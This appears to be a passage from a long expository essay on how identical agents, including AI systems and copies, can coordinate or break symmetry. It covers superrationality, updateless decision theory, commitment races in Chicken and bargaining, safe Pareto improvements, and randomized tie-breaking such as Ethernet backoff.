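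Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, restates Hofstadter's rule for players who don't randomize. In a symmetric game, the players consider only the outcomes in which everyone chooses the same action, and pick the best. Fourny extends the idea to asymmetric games, provided that no player is indifferent between two outcomes. The anti-coordination game doesn't meet that condition. Fourny suggests changing the payoffs slightly to remove ties, but if the game stays symmetric, Hofstadter's rule selects the better of the two collisions.

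### The relabelling problem

Renaming one player's actions turns the coordination game into the anti-coordination game, as in the two penny games. This is a problem for superrationality, because the best common strategy earns 1 in the coordination game but only 1/2 in the anti-coordination game.

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* accepts the reasoning in both games, and with it the result that a theory built for agents with copies can treat two games differently when only their names differ. It holds that no future theory of rationality can repair this. The paper therefore lowers expectations for such theories, which people had hoped would give a tidier account of games than the usual one, perhaps with a single solution that is always efficient.

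Several readers denied that anything needed repair. One, who works on distributed computing, pointed out that agreement and symmetry breaking are separate problems in that field, so a method that solves one shouldn't be expected to solve the other. Another argued that whether two games count as the same depends on which features one wants to preserve, and that for copies the names are one of those features. The author replied that the second argument explains nothing, because if the right move in the prisoner's dilemma turned out to depend on sunspots, one could equally declare sunspots part of the game.

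The comparison with sunspots seems unfair, because names obviously affect what happens when two copies produce the same output. The essay's author is right, however, that this has a drawback, since a superrational agent can't work from the payoff table alone, as game theorists normally do.

A third reader suggested telling the players which of them is player 1 and which is player 2, so that each can choose the action with its own number. The author answered that players who can tell themselves apart might also act differently in the prisoner's dilemma. Hofstadter's argument requires the players to be in the same situation, and giving them different numbers makes their situations different. The agents need a way to use their numbers when that helps them and ignore them when it doesn't.

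### One plan for all the copies

Updateless decision theory (UDT) offers such a way. The computer engineer Wei Dai devised it for agents whose decision procedure may run in several places at once. An agent that follows UDT evaluates its choices as if it had not yet seen its own observations, which also affects how it responds to threats.

In the first version, UDT1, an agent evaluates each action by considering what would happen if every copy with the same observation took it. Dai found a simple case that UDT1 seemed to get wrong. Two copies can't communicate. One receives the number 1 and the other receives 2, and each must output A or B. Each copy gets $10 if the outputs differ and nothing otherwise. Both care about the total.

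Copy 1 considers what would happen if copies that see a 1 output A. The result also depends on copy 2, which sees a 2, so its output is left unspecified. Outputting B looks just as good to copy 1. If both copies break the tie alphabetically, both output A and they get nothing.

Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, has each copy choose a complete map from inputs to outputs, on the assumption that every copy uses the same map. There are four:

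| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two maps tie for best. Both copies run the same procedure, so they break the tie in the same way, for example by taking the map that comes first in the table. Each then looks up its own number in that map, so copy 1 outputs A and copy 2 outputs B. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies can compare maps in the same way. The map with the highest total has both copies cooperate, so their different numbers don't prevent cooperation.

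One objection was that UDT1 didn't need fixing. It includes what Dai called a mathematical intuition, a component that estimates how the world will turn out, given the agent's input and output. Suppose this component leads copy 1 to expect B from copy 2, and copy 2 to expect A from copy 1. Copy 1 then outputs A and copy 2 outputs B, because each expects $20 from that choice and nothing from the other. UDT1 does succeed in this case, but only because of these expectations, and nothing in UDT1 produces them. UDT1 is equally compatible with a component that leads each copy to expect A from the other, and then both would output B and get nothing.

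*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a short online essay, makes a different case for choosing a single plan. If all the players want the same thing, the plan with the highest expected payoff is a Nash equilibrium, so an agent can follow it without assuming that the others are copies, as long as they are rational enough to find the same plan. The essay leaves out the prisoner's dilemma, where the players want different things.

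In the discussion below the essay, one reader suggested that UDT1.1 amounts to assuming a common tie-breaking rule. The essay's author disagreed and offered two games. In the first, both copies prefer that copy 1 choose A and copy 2 choose B, rather than the reverse. This removes the tie, but a UDT1 agent that relies on proofs still can't prove what its own output would earn, because the payoff also depends on the output of a copy with a different observation. In the second, an experimenter tells Alice and Bob separately which of two buttons to press. They get $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one does, and nothing otherwise. Obeying is the only sensible plan, but the UDT1 agent is stuck for the same reason. The reader replied that an agent working with probabilities would simply obey, unless it thought that obeying made the other agent less likely to obey.

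They were partly talking about different agents, one that needs proofs and one that uses estimates. But the two games show that choosing a map not only breaks a tie but also frees each copy from having to guess what the other will do. The tie in Dai's original example is a separate problem, which copies resolve easily because they have the same rule for ties. Agents with different rules could both adopt UDT1.1 and still fail to coordinate.

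UDT1.1 also requires the copies to have different inputs. If both receive the number 1, any deterministic map gives them the same output, so every map has a payoff of zero.

### Embedded equilibrium

Hofstadter had to stipulate that his players were alike. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) consider agents that infer this themselves. The agents are built on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, such as the language models behind chatbots. The paper reports that when these agents plan optimally, they consistently settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas, where the usual theory predicts that both sides will defect. Its explanation is that such a model predicts its own actions along with everything else, so an agent's inclination to cooperate is evidence that a similar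 partner will cooperate too. The paper proposes replacing Nash equilibrium with "embedded equilibrium".

An earlier paper by much the same team, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), gives the full theory. It begins with a subjective version of the concept, which has two conditions. First, each agent must choose the best action according to its own beliefs, and what it expects of the others can change depending on which action it supposes it takes. Second, its beliefs must agree with what actually happens.

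For example, suppose two agents in a prisoner's dilemma each assign a 99% chance to mutual cooperation and a 1% chance to mutual defection. Each expects the other to cooperate if it cooperates and defect if it defects, so cooperating is better. The 1% can then shrink towards zero. In the limit, both agents cooperate with certainty, as both expected, and the two conditions hold. This is an equilibrium form of evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues defend it by arguing that an agent's decision is part of the world it predicts, not an intervention from outside.

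They also show how agents could come to believe that they are alike. Two copies play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently at random from the same collection as its own. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn at random would have acted as the agents have so far. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, cooperating becomes the better choice once α exceeds m/(1 + m).

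Before the first round m is 1, so the agents cooperate immediately only if α is above 1/2. Suppose that α is 0.1 and that each early round of mutual defection halves m. After three rounds the threshold is 1/9, which is still too high. After four it is 1/17, and the agents cooperate from the fifth round on because acting alike for several rounds has convinced them that they are alike. If α is too small for the threshold ever to fall below it, they defect forever.

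*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) notes that the subjective concept doesn't require accurate beliefs about actions the agents never take. Two agents that always cooperate never find out what would have happened if one had defected. They could be unrelated, wrongly believe that the other would match any defection, and still satisfy both conditions.

Embedded equilibrium proper is stricter. The agents must have common knowledge of how their policies may depend on one another, and they use this to work out what the others would do if they themselves acted differently. Somebody has to supply that information, and the result depends on it. If the agents assume that their policies are independent, every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium. If they assume that they are copies, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is also an embedded equilibrium.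 The concept makes Hofstadter's reasoning precise, but it doesn't settle his dispute with Nagel, because a causal decision theorist would reject this way of working out what a different action would earn.

Real models also differ from the ideal agents in the 2025 paper, which can't run on any computer and whose predictions agree partly because they all consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lose the grain of truth that their convergence proofs require. Kundu and colleagues found that real language models vary drastically in how they respond to being told that a partner is similar.

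The cooperation reported in 2026 comes from social dilemmas, in which the agents do well by acting alike. In the anti-coordination game, the same reasoning can make a collision an equilibrium. Suppose each agent is nearly certain that both will play A, and gives the remaining probability to both playing B. Each agent then expects to collide whichever action it takes, so A is as good as B. Both play A, their predictions are correct, and they get 0. Repeating the game does not help if the agents start with the same beliefs and break ties by the same fixed rule, because they then choose the same action in every round. Each collision gives each agent more evidence that the other is a copy, which lowers the payoff it expects from either action.

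## Commitment and the race to commit first

A driver in Chicken doesn't have to predict the other driver if it can fix its own choice first and let the other see it. In the usual illustration, one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other sees that going straight would now mean a crash, and swerves. The driver without a steering wheel gets 4 and the other gets 1. Game theorists use the term commitment for a binding restriction on one's own later choices that others can observe.

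### Winning by giving up a choice

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gave the classic account of why this works. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and $16,000 to its owner, so any price in between suits both. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying more would now leave him worse off than not buying, so the owner has to accept about $16,000 or lose the sale.

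The tactic fails if the buyer can cancel the bet, because the owner can then wait for him to do so. It also fails if the owner never hears of it and holds out for more. The buyer also has to bet first, because if the owner has already made a similar bet against selling for less than $20,000, the buyer's bet only guarantees no sale.

A commitment has to be visible to work, so the other side can defend itself by refusing to look. A driver who wears a blindfold won't react if the other driver throws away the steering wheel, so the other driver gains nothing by doing it. If both drivers wear blindfolds, they are back in the original game. But a blindfold works only if the other driver notices it in time, so it is a kind of commitment too.

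A commitment made in software can be easier to verify than a bet or a blindfold, because an agent can publish the code that will decide for it. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that this transparency lets agents check each other's cooperative commitments, but may also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

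### The same game one stage earlier

If one driver can throw away its steering wheel, so can an identical driver. The calculations in this subsection are the author's own.

Before playing Chicken, two drivers simultaneously choose whether to commit to going straight or to wait, and then each sees what the other chose. If only one commits, that driver gets 4, and the other swerves and gets 1. If both commit, they crash. If both wait, they play the mixed equilibrium of the original game, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.

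| Commitment stage | Wait | Commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Commit** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken again, with a lower payoff for mutual restraint. Let c be the probability that the other driver commits. Committing has an expected payoff of 4(1 − c), and waiting has an expected payoff of c + 2(1 − c) = 2 − c. These are equal when c = 2/3, so in the symmetric equilibrium each driver commits with probability 2/3. Both commit 4/9 of the time, and each driver's expected payoff is 4/3, down from 2 when neither could commit. Some crashes also still happen after both wait, so the drivers now crash in 47% of encounters overall, up from 25%.

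An even earlier chance to commit makes things worse. If both drivers pass it up, they reach the stage just described, which is worth 4/3 to each. The same calculation gives an expected payoff of 12/11, or about 1.09. As more stages are added, the payoff falls towards 1, which a driver could have had by always swerving, and the crash rate rises towards 60%.

These drivers randomize separately, but deterministic copies with the same information either both commit and get 0, or both wait. If the copies treat their choices as one, as Hofstadter recommended, they have no reason to race, because they each get 3 if they wait and then swerve.

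Commitment can also help identical agents when they don't care who does which job. Suppose two agents in the anti-coordination game can commit to A beforehand. If only one commits, the other plays B and both get 1. If both commit, both play A and get 0. If neither commits, they toss fair coins and get 1/2 on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with probability 1/3 and the average payoff is 2/3. The extra stage gives them another chance to end up in different roles, and neither has a reason to compete for a particular role.

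### Impasse in bargaining

Economists have studied the same problem in bargaining over money, where incompatible commitments produce an impasse instead of a crash. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, two bargainers each demand a share of a sum. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each bargainer only then learns how much they would lose by backing down, and decides whether to do so. Both may therefore demand a lot and then find that backing down is worse for them than an impasse.

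In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, each of two bargainers can attempt a binding commitment at a small cost. If attempts never fail, three outcomes survive the repeated deletion of dominated strategies. One bargainer takes everything in two of them, and conflict is likely in the third. If each attempt succeeds only with probability q, a single outcome survives, and its probability of conflict is q², or 81% when commitments work 90% of the time.

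A small chance of failure eliminates the peaceful outcomes because it leads both bargainers to attempt commitment. A bargainer whose opponent claims everything gets nothing by giving in. It loses very little by attempting its own commitment, and it wins everything if its attempt succeeds and the opponent's fails.

Yielding in Chicken is worth 1 instead of 0, so unreliable commitments do less damage there. Suppose each driver's attempt to commit works half the time, and both see which attempts worked before they play. By the author's own calculation, both drivers always try to commit, and each averages 1.75. That is more than the 4/3 they get with perfectly reliable commitments, but less than 2.

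*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) presents a later model in which commitments decay at random over time. The bargainers start with incompatible offers and hold out until one commitment decays, then agree. Faster decay makes the terms more equal. Random decay would also end an impasse between copies if their commitments decayed independently, because chance would determine which one gives way. If both commitments lapsed at the same moment, the copies would be in identical positions again.

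When there are more than two bargainers, the voting rule affects whether commitments can lead to an inefficient outcome. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than some threshold, and each declaration binds with a certain probability. If a proposal needs everyone's consent, an inefficient equilibrium always exists. Under any majority rule, including one that requires a large majority, every equilibrium is efficient. A plausible reason is that the others can leave a stubborn player out of the deal, which isn't possible in a two-player game like Chicken.

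### Committing before learning about the other

These models set the moment at which agents can commit. An AI agent might choose that moment itself, and would then have a reason to commit early. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls "consequentialists" both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves. He uses the term for agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about.

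If such an agent learns that its opponent has committed to going straight, its best response is to swerve. An opponent that foresees this has an incentive to commit, so the agent's tendency to learn and respond leaves it worse off. It would do better to commit before it learns what the opponent has done, so that the opponent learns of the commitment and swerves instead.

Kokotajlo uses "before" to mean the order in which each agent makes commitments and learns about the other's, not the order in clock time. An agent could discover a commitment by reading code or simulating its opponent, or perhaps just by thinking carefully about what the opponent would do. Thinking is therefore risky as well as useful. Each agent benefits from committing while it still knows very little, even though the agents would collectively benefit from learning more first.

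In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what a fair division is, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet many years later, they are locked into war. Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem, and he doesn't present disaster as the default outcome, but he thinks software could make drastic commitments much more easily than people, who can't rewrite their own code.

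Neither of two copies with the same information can win such a race. If one commits after a thousand steps of reasoning, so does the other, and each has learned as much about its opponent as the other has. If they commit after ten steps instead, they still crash, but after less thought. They do avoid the war in the example, because they have the same idea of fairness.

### Refusing to reward a commitment

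The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and the first considers $5 each to be fair. The second demands $6 and threatens that both will get nothing otherwise. In the first agent's place, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The second agent would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so the demand wouldn't pay, however early the agent made it.

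The same idea works in Chicken, again by the author's calculation. If a driver swerves with probability s when facing a committed opponent, the opponent's expected payoff is 4s. If both drivers would otherwise have swerved and received 3 each, committing is unprofitable only if s is below 3/4. If they would otherwise have played the mixed equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 2 each, s has to be below 1/2. The policy doesn't lower the driver's payoff if it deters the opponent from committing. If the opponent commits anyway, the two crash more than a quarter of the time in the first case and more than half the time in the second.

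In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit told a story that shows both the benefit and the danger of commitment. Two men share a desert island. One always carries out his threats, and he enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave makes himself ignore all threats and lets the other man know. Threatening him no longer makes sense, so he is free. Then the other man forgets about the change and demands a coconut under the same threat. The former slave refuses, and both of them die.

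Kokotajlo agreed that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle such cases well. But he worried that developers might build agents that simply respond as well as they can to whatever they face, or that an AI might make its commitments during an early stage when it behaves this way. Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Though he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, he didn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general rule.

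Another difficulty is that an opponent can use the same method to defend a different standard of fairness. If it considers $6 its proper share, it can punish agents that insist on $5 to try to make that demand unprofitable. Each side then tries to shape the other's incentives and expects the other to adapt.

Copies at least have the same standard, though they may apply it to different information. If they know that they share the policy, neither gains by committing, so the race ends. But they still have to decide who goes straight in Chicken, or who takes which job in the anti-coordination game.

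### Updateless agents and their priors

Updateless decision theory seems to remove the reason to rush to commit, because an updateless agent's plan can already include a response to an opponent's commitment. In Chicken, for example, the agent can plan to go straight often enough that the opponent regrets committing. Yudkowsky argued that such an agent never needs to avoid information, because it reacts to news as its earlier self would have wanted.

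Martín Soto, who has worked on formal versions of updatelessness, objects that the best plan depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with. An agent that expects most opponents to be timid will plan to be aggressive no matter what it observes. If two such agents meet, they clash even though both have followed their theory correctly.

The prior doesn't have to be very optimistic for this to happen. In the commitment stage of Chicken, let y be the probability that an agent gives to its opponent's waiting. Committing then has an expected payoff of 4y, and waiting has an expected payoff of 2y + (1 − y) = 1 + y. Committing is better whenever y is above 1/3. Two agents that each see a 40% chance that the other will wait both expect 1.6 from committing and 1.4 from waiting. Both commit, and both get 0. (This calculation is the author's own.)

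Soto thinks the trade-off behind this is fundamental. An agent that lets its action depend on what it learns can avoid crashes, but it also gives others a way to steer it. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't remove the trade-off. If that decision depends on the facts, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent could have made the decision at the start.

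Greater intelligence won't necessarily solve this problem, because it gives agents better ways to gain at each other's expense as well as better ways to coordinate. Soto compares the task to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which doesn't get easier as one improves, because the copy improves too. He accepts that many practical measures could help, and that they might work very well for the agents that actually exist.

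Updateless agents that know they are copies avoid the clash because they can see that a shared plan to commit would make them both crash. Soto's objection applies fully to agents that differ and to copies that wrongly believe they differ.

### Conditional commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives an example of a failed commitment in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done, and both lock in their demands before they find out.

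A natural fix is for each AI to demand 60% unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that the AIs would adopt this policy. Each may expect an opponent that sees the exception to exploit it by demanding more, and may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment.

Even if identical agents accept the condition, its effect depends on the game. In Chicken, suppose each driver commits to going straight unless the other has made the same commitment, in which case they swerve. Both drivers then swerve, and each gets 3. In the anti-coordination game, the corresponding rule is to take A unless the other agent has also committed to A, in which case they take B. Both agents then take B and collide.

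*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies a more powerful kind of condition. Each player submits a device that can examine a public random signal and the other players' devices. If all the devices are the expected ones, each carries out its part of an agreed plan. If one player has submitted a different device, the others punish that player. Each device's response depends on which devices the others submitted, not on what those devices will decide, so the conditions don't become circular.

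A plan for Chicken could have the first driver go straight if the signal is heads and the second go straight if it is tails. They would never crash, and each would get an average payoff of 2.5. The plan also decides who yields, but only because each driver knows whether it is the first or the second. Copies that didn't know this would read the same signal and make the same move.

The devices can also protect private information. In one of Di Giovanni and Clifton's examples, a country could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong, but the other country's inspectors would discover a weak point that their side could attack. The first country therefore keeps its strength secret, and the war goes ahead. With conditional devices, it can choose to reveal its strength only to a country whose device rules out attacking the weak point.

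Many plans can be equilibria, as in Tennenholtz's theorem about programs. In Chicken they include both drivers swerving, the drivers taking turns according to a signal, and one driver always giving way. Strangers would still have to agree on a plan, but copies would submit the same device without discussion, which is enough if the plan treats both drivers alike.

### A delay before commitments bind

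The Boomerang protocol tries to use the order in which agents commit. Agents register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, which records the time of each. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and until then its maker can withdraw it. Only the agent whose commitment binds later may make its final decision depend on the other agent's decision.

Suppose the delay is one minute. One second after the start, Alice commits to going straight. Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. With ordinary commitments, they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine". Alice keeps hers, so Bob's is withdrawn and he swerves. Both submit their decisions in a scrambled form that fixes the content without revealing it, and unscramble them after the deadline. If the decisions were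 visible earlier, there would be a new race to announce a final decision. Anyone who learns an agent's decision early can cancel that agent's commitment, which discourages agents from leaking their decisions.

Bob could still refuse to withdraw and hope to frighten Alice. But both know that he has a safe option and she doesn't, so the protocol gives them an obvious way to divide the roles. Another rule lets them trade afterwards. In the designer's example, Alice gets 10 for going straight while Bob loses 20 for swerving into a shrubbery. Bob offers to stop, concede publicly that she is the braver driver, and pay her 1. That leaves Alice with 11 and Bob with −1.

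If two copies commit at the same recorded moment, neither commitment binds later, so neither agent may use the conditional option. Each has to decide alone whether to withdraw, which is another game of Chicken. A system that records entries one at a time would always put one of them first, perhaps because of a tiny network delay. The shared system would then break the tie, and the protocol would decide who yields as well as prevent the crash. The protocol also depends on agents not making binding commitments elsewhere, which its designer considers the hardest part to arrange.

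### Making the crash less costly

Another approach changes only what happens when both sides insist. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents play so that, whatever they would have done otherwise, none is worse off and sometimes at least one is better off. Agents can accept it without agreeing on who would have won the contest.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate this with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative. The representatives can demand the desert or refrain, and they can send an army or only a leader. An unarmed country does very badly against an armed one, so both send armies and play this game:

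| With armies | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries went unarmed, the payoffs would be the same except that if both demanded the desert, each would get 1 instead of a war. So each parliament instructs its representative to go unarmed, on condition that the other parliament does the same, and to treat the outcome where both demand the desert as if it still meant a loss of 3. The representatives face the same table as before and should play it the same way, but if both demand the desert, there is no war.

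The pretended loss is essential because, under the true payoffs of the unarmed game, demanding would be better whatever the other side did, so both representatives would always demand. A country that had expected its rival to give way would then be worse off for accepting the change.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. The author calculates that without the new instructions, war breaks out in 1/16 of cases and each country's average payoff is 3/4. With the instructions, the average is 1. Deterministic copies that both always demand the desert gain much more, getting 1 each instead of −3. The instructions don't make simultaneous demands any less likely, and they don't determine who gets the desert.

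The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a related proposal, in which agents simulate a war and honour the result. This would decide who yields, unless the agents are so evenly matched that neither wins the simulation. The group also notes a moral hazard, in which agents demand more because conflict does less harm. Other agents will agree to the arrangement only if it doesn't encourage this.

### Renegotiating, paying and betting

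*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other's code. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep to their original strategies.

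Suppose two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot gives their users payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. Two copies that each insist on their own user's favourite slot will always disagree. If they can renegotiate, they can fall back on the third slot, so each user gets 1.

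The assistants could also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and that would recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable results, which can depend on the other program's set. They prove that, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to refuse a fallback that gives each of them at least the worst payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. One assumption is that opponents won't punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. In Chicken, the guaranteed payoff is 1, the same as for yielding, and players may fail to do any better.

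Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why drivers in Chicken might not agree to toss a coin for the right to go straight. If each expects the other to swerve, both think they would lose by agreeing. Drivers may also pretend to expect the other to swerve to get better terms.

In their alternative, the drivers play a token game, in which each writes "straight" or "swerve" on paper and a binding agreement determines what they then do and pay. The token game has to keep the strategic structure of the original so that the drivers write what they would have done. Payments between the drivers aren't enough to improve the Chicken game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Both swerving already gives the highest total, so each driver's payoff of 3 has to stay the same. Raising the payoffs below 3 without changing the structure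 would then lower the 4.

The drivers can get around this with an outside bettor. They agree that they will both swerve in reality, whatever they write. They make payments so that each ends up with the payoff that the two written choices would have given it. If one writes "straight" and the other "swerve", the second driver pays 1 to the first and 1 to the bettor, which leaves the first with 4 and the second with 1. If both write "straight", each pays the bettor 3 and is left with 0. The bettor buys the right to these payments in advance, and the drivers share the price.

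The author calculates that this right is worth 2 to a bettor who expects the drivers to play the mixed equilibrium. If the bettor pays 2, each driver's average rises from 2 to 3. A bettor who knows that the drivers are two deterministic copies bound to write "straight" would pay up to 6. At 6, each copy would receive 3 and later pay 3, leaving it with the 3 it gets from swerving. The scheme works only if agents can transfer payoffs like money and the drivers don't learn the price before they write.

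Few such repairs are possible in the anti-coordination game. When two taxis drive to the same place, the only remedy is to send one of them elsewhere. Both agents would accept an agreement that assigns A to the first and B to the second, but copies can carry it out only if they can tell which of them is first.

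## Breaking the tie at random

Agents that can't settle their roles by committing first can still settle them at random. The proof that copies stay alike assumes that their random bits are the same in every round. If each copy tosses its own coin, one may get heads and the other tails, so the same procedure can lead one to choose A and the other B.

How well random choice works depends on what else the agents can do. Agents that have one attempt and can't communicate may well collide. If they can try again, a collision mostly delays them. If they can exchange even one message, they can make failure as rare as they like.

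### One silent choice

Yuan and colleagues worked out the best that copies can do in a single step without messages. Suppose N agents each pick one of K targets, with K at least as large as N, and all of them draw from the same probability distribution. The probability that they all pick different targets is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

They reach this limit when each agent is equally likely to choose any target. The second agent then avoids the first agent's target with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both earlier targets with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. Favouring some targets makes collisions more likely. Two agents with two targets succeed at most half the time, as in the anti-coordination game. With eight targets, the limit is 87.5% for two agents and about 21% for five.

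When two agents have to clear eight targets that each need exactly one agent, they need at least four steps, which start with eight, six, four and two targets remaining. The probability that they finish in four steps without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27. A collision is most likely in the last step, because only two targets are left.

These limits hold for every model, prompt and temperature, as long as the agents draw from the same distribution. Language models can do much worse. By the author's calculation, two agents that picked evenly among the remaining targets would clear all eight within ten steps 98% of the time. Pairs of language-model agents with identical descriptions did so in 12.7% of episodes at temperature 0.7 and 11.3% at temperature 1. Raising the temperature adds independent randomness to each agent's choices, but those choices were evidently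 still far from even.

Choosing each target with equal probability works poorly when the agents need to meet, since two agents choosing among eight targets pick the same one only 1/8 of the time. They can be sure of meeting only if they always choose the same target, which guarantees a collision when they need to separate.

Yuan and colleagues' second bound covers agents with different distributions. It uses the total variation distance δ, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no target in common. Two agents pick different targets with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)²/K and the same target with probability at most 1 − δ. With eight targets and δ = 0.5, for example, they differ at most 31/32 of the time and meet at most half the time. (For larger teams, the limit on differing depends on the most similar pair, and the limit on meeting depends on the least similar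 pair.)

Two agents are therefore certain to differ only if their distributions don't overlap at all, and they can be certain to meet only if their distributions are identical. A team that faces both kinds of target has to change δ to suit each one. When the agents had to divide the targets, the best prompting method that Yuan and colleagues tested reached a δ of 0.78 on the first step. The method relied on the agents having different role names, because independent coin flips alone leave δ at 0.

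### Using a success as a precedent

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies repeated coordination games in which the players want the same thing but have no common names for their actions. Without common names, matching and differing are the same task when there are only two actions, so the solution also works in the anti-coordination game.

The players choose at random until they succeed, and then treat the successful round as a precedent. In the anti-coordination game, players who toss fair coins succeed half the time, so they fail once on average before their first success. Over 100 rounds they each average about 0.99 per round, compared with 0.5 if they keep tossing coins.

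The precedent works because the agents no longer have the same information. One remembers playing A, and the other remembers playing B. Both can follow the rule "repeat what you did when we succeeded" and continue to act differently. Haller and Crawford also found cases in which players should sometimes choose an action that is bad for the current round, in the hope of creating a useful precedent.

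Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that players who succeed in one round still don't know how to continue. Both could repeat their actions, or both could swap them in every round, and the two plans are equally good. If one player repeats and the other swaps, they fail in the next round. Goyal and Janssen conclude that rational players need some existing convention before they can learn a new one. This is a difficulty for strangers, but copies have the same rule for continuing.

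More options can make the problem easier. Suppose two players have to pick the same one of three objects that they have no common names for, and each can see afterwards what the other picked. If they pick different objects in the first round, only one object remains that neither has picked, and both can choose it in the second. Goyal and Janssen accept that rational players can find this solution by themselves, because no other plan is as good. The plan doesn't work with two objects, because players who pick differently have then picked both.

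Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, calculated the best possible results for any number of objects:

| Objects | Average rounds needed | Certain to match by round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | never certain |
| 3 | 1⅔ | 2 |
| 4 | 2½ | never certain |
| 5 | 2⅓ | 3 |
| 6 | 2⅔ | never certain |

Copies can't be sure of making different choices by a deadline. The guarantees for three and five objects are consistent with this rule because the players in those cases need to make the same choice.

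Two players need at most three rounds on average, however many objects there are. If the first round fails, each player can choose at random between its own first object and the other player's. Each later round succeeds half the time, so the players need two more rounds on average. Kuusisto and Rönnholm show that a method of this kind works in every two-player game in which the players win or lose together.

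Conflict over the roles affects which precedent is best. In Chicken, the first driver to go straight while the other swerves could keep going straight in every later round, earning 4 to the other's 1, or the drivers could take turns and average 2.5 each. In *Breaking the Symmetry*, Bhaskar (1997) found that a slight conflict of interest often leaves a single best convention, whereas players with identical interests have several equally good ones. This is plausibly because the size of the winner's reward affects how hard both players push for the better role at the start, and so how often they collide.

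### Random delays and random forks

Computer networks use chance to decide which computer sends first. In *Ethernet*, Metcalfe and Boggs described a network in which computers send data over a common cable without central control. If two computers transmit at once, both detect the interference, stop, and wait a random time before trying again. The one with the shorter delay starts first, and the other waits until it finishes.

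Computers that choose among short random delays often tie, but longer delays waste time. CodeProject's *Speed matters* describes the usual compromise, exponential backoff. After a collision, each computer waits for a random number of time slots below a maximum, which is 2 after the first collision and doubles with each further one, up to 1,024. Two computers therefore tie with probability 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and the chance that they tie all three times is 1/64. The slots are like the targets in Yuan and colleagues' bound. Doubling adds more slots when collisions suggest that there are too few, so no computer needs to know how many others are competing.

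The dining philosophers can use a coin in a similar way. In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, a hungry philosopher tosses a coin to decide which fork to pick up first and waits until it is free. If the other fork is free too, the philosopher picks it up and eats. Otherwise the philosopher puts the first fork down and tosses again.

Lehmann and Rabin proved that permanent deadlock has probability zero, even if a hostile scheduler chooses who acts next using the results of all past tosses. Sooner or later, two neighbours will both toss "outward", so neither reaches first for the fork between them. One of them then has a good chance of finding that fork free and eating.

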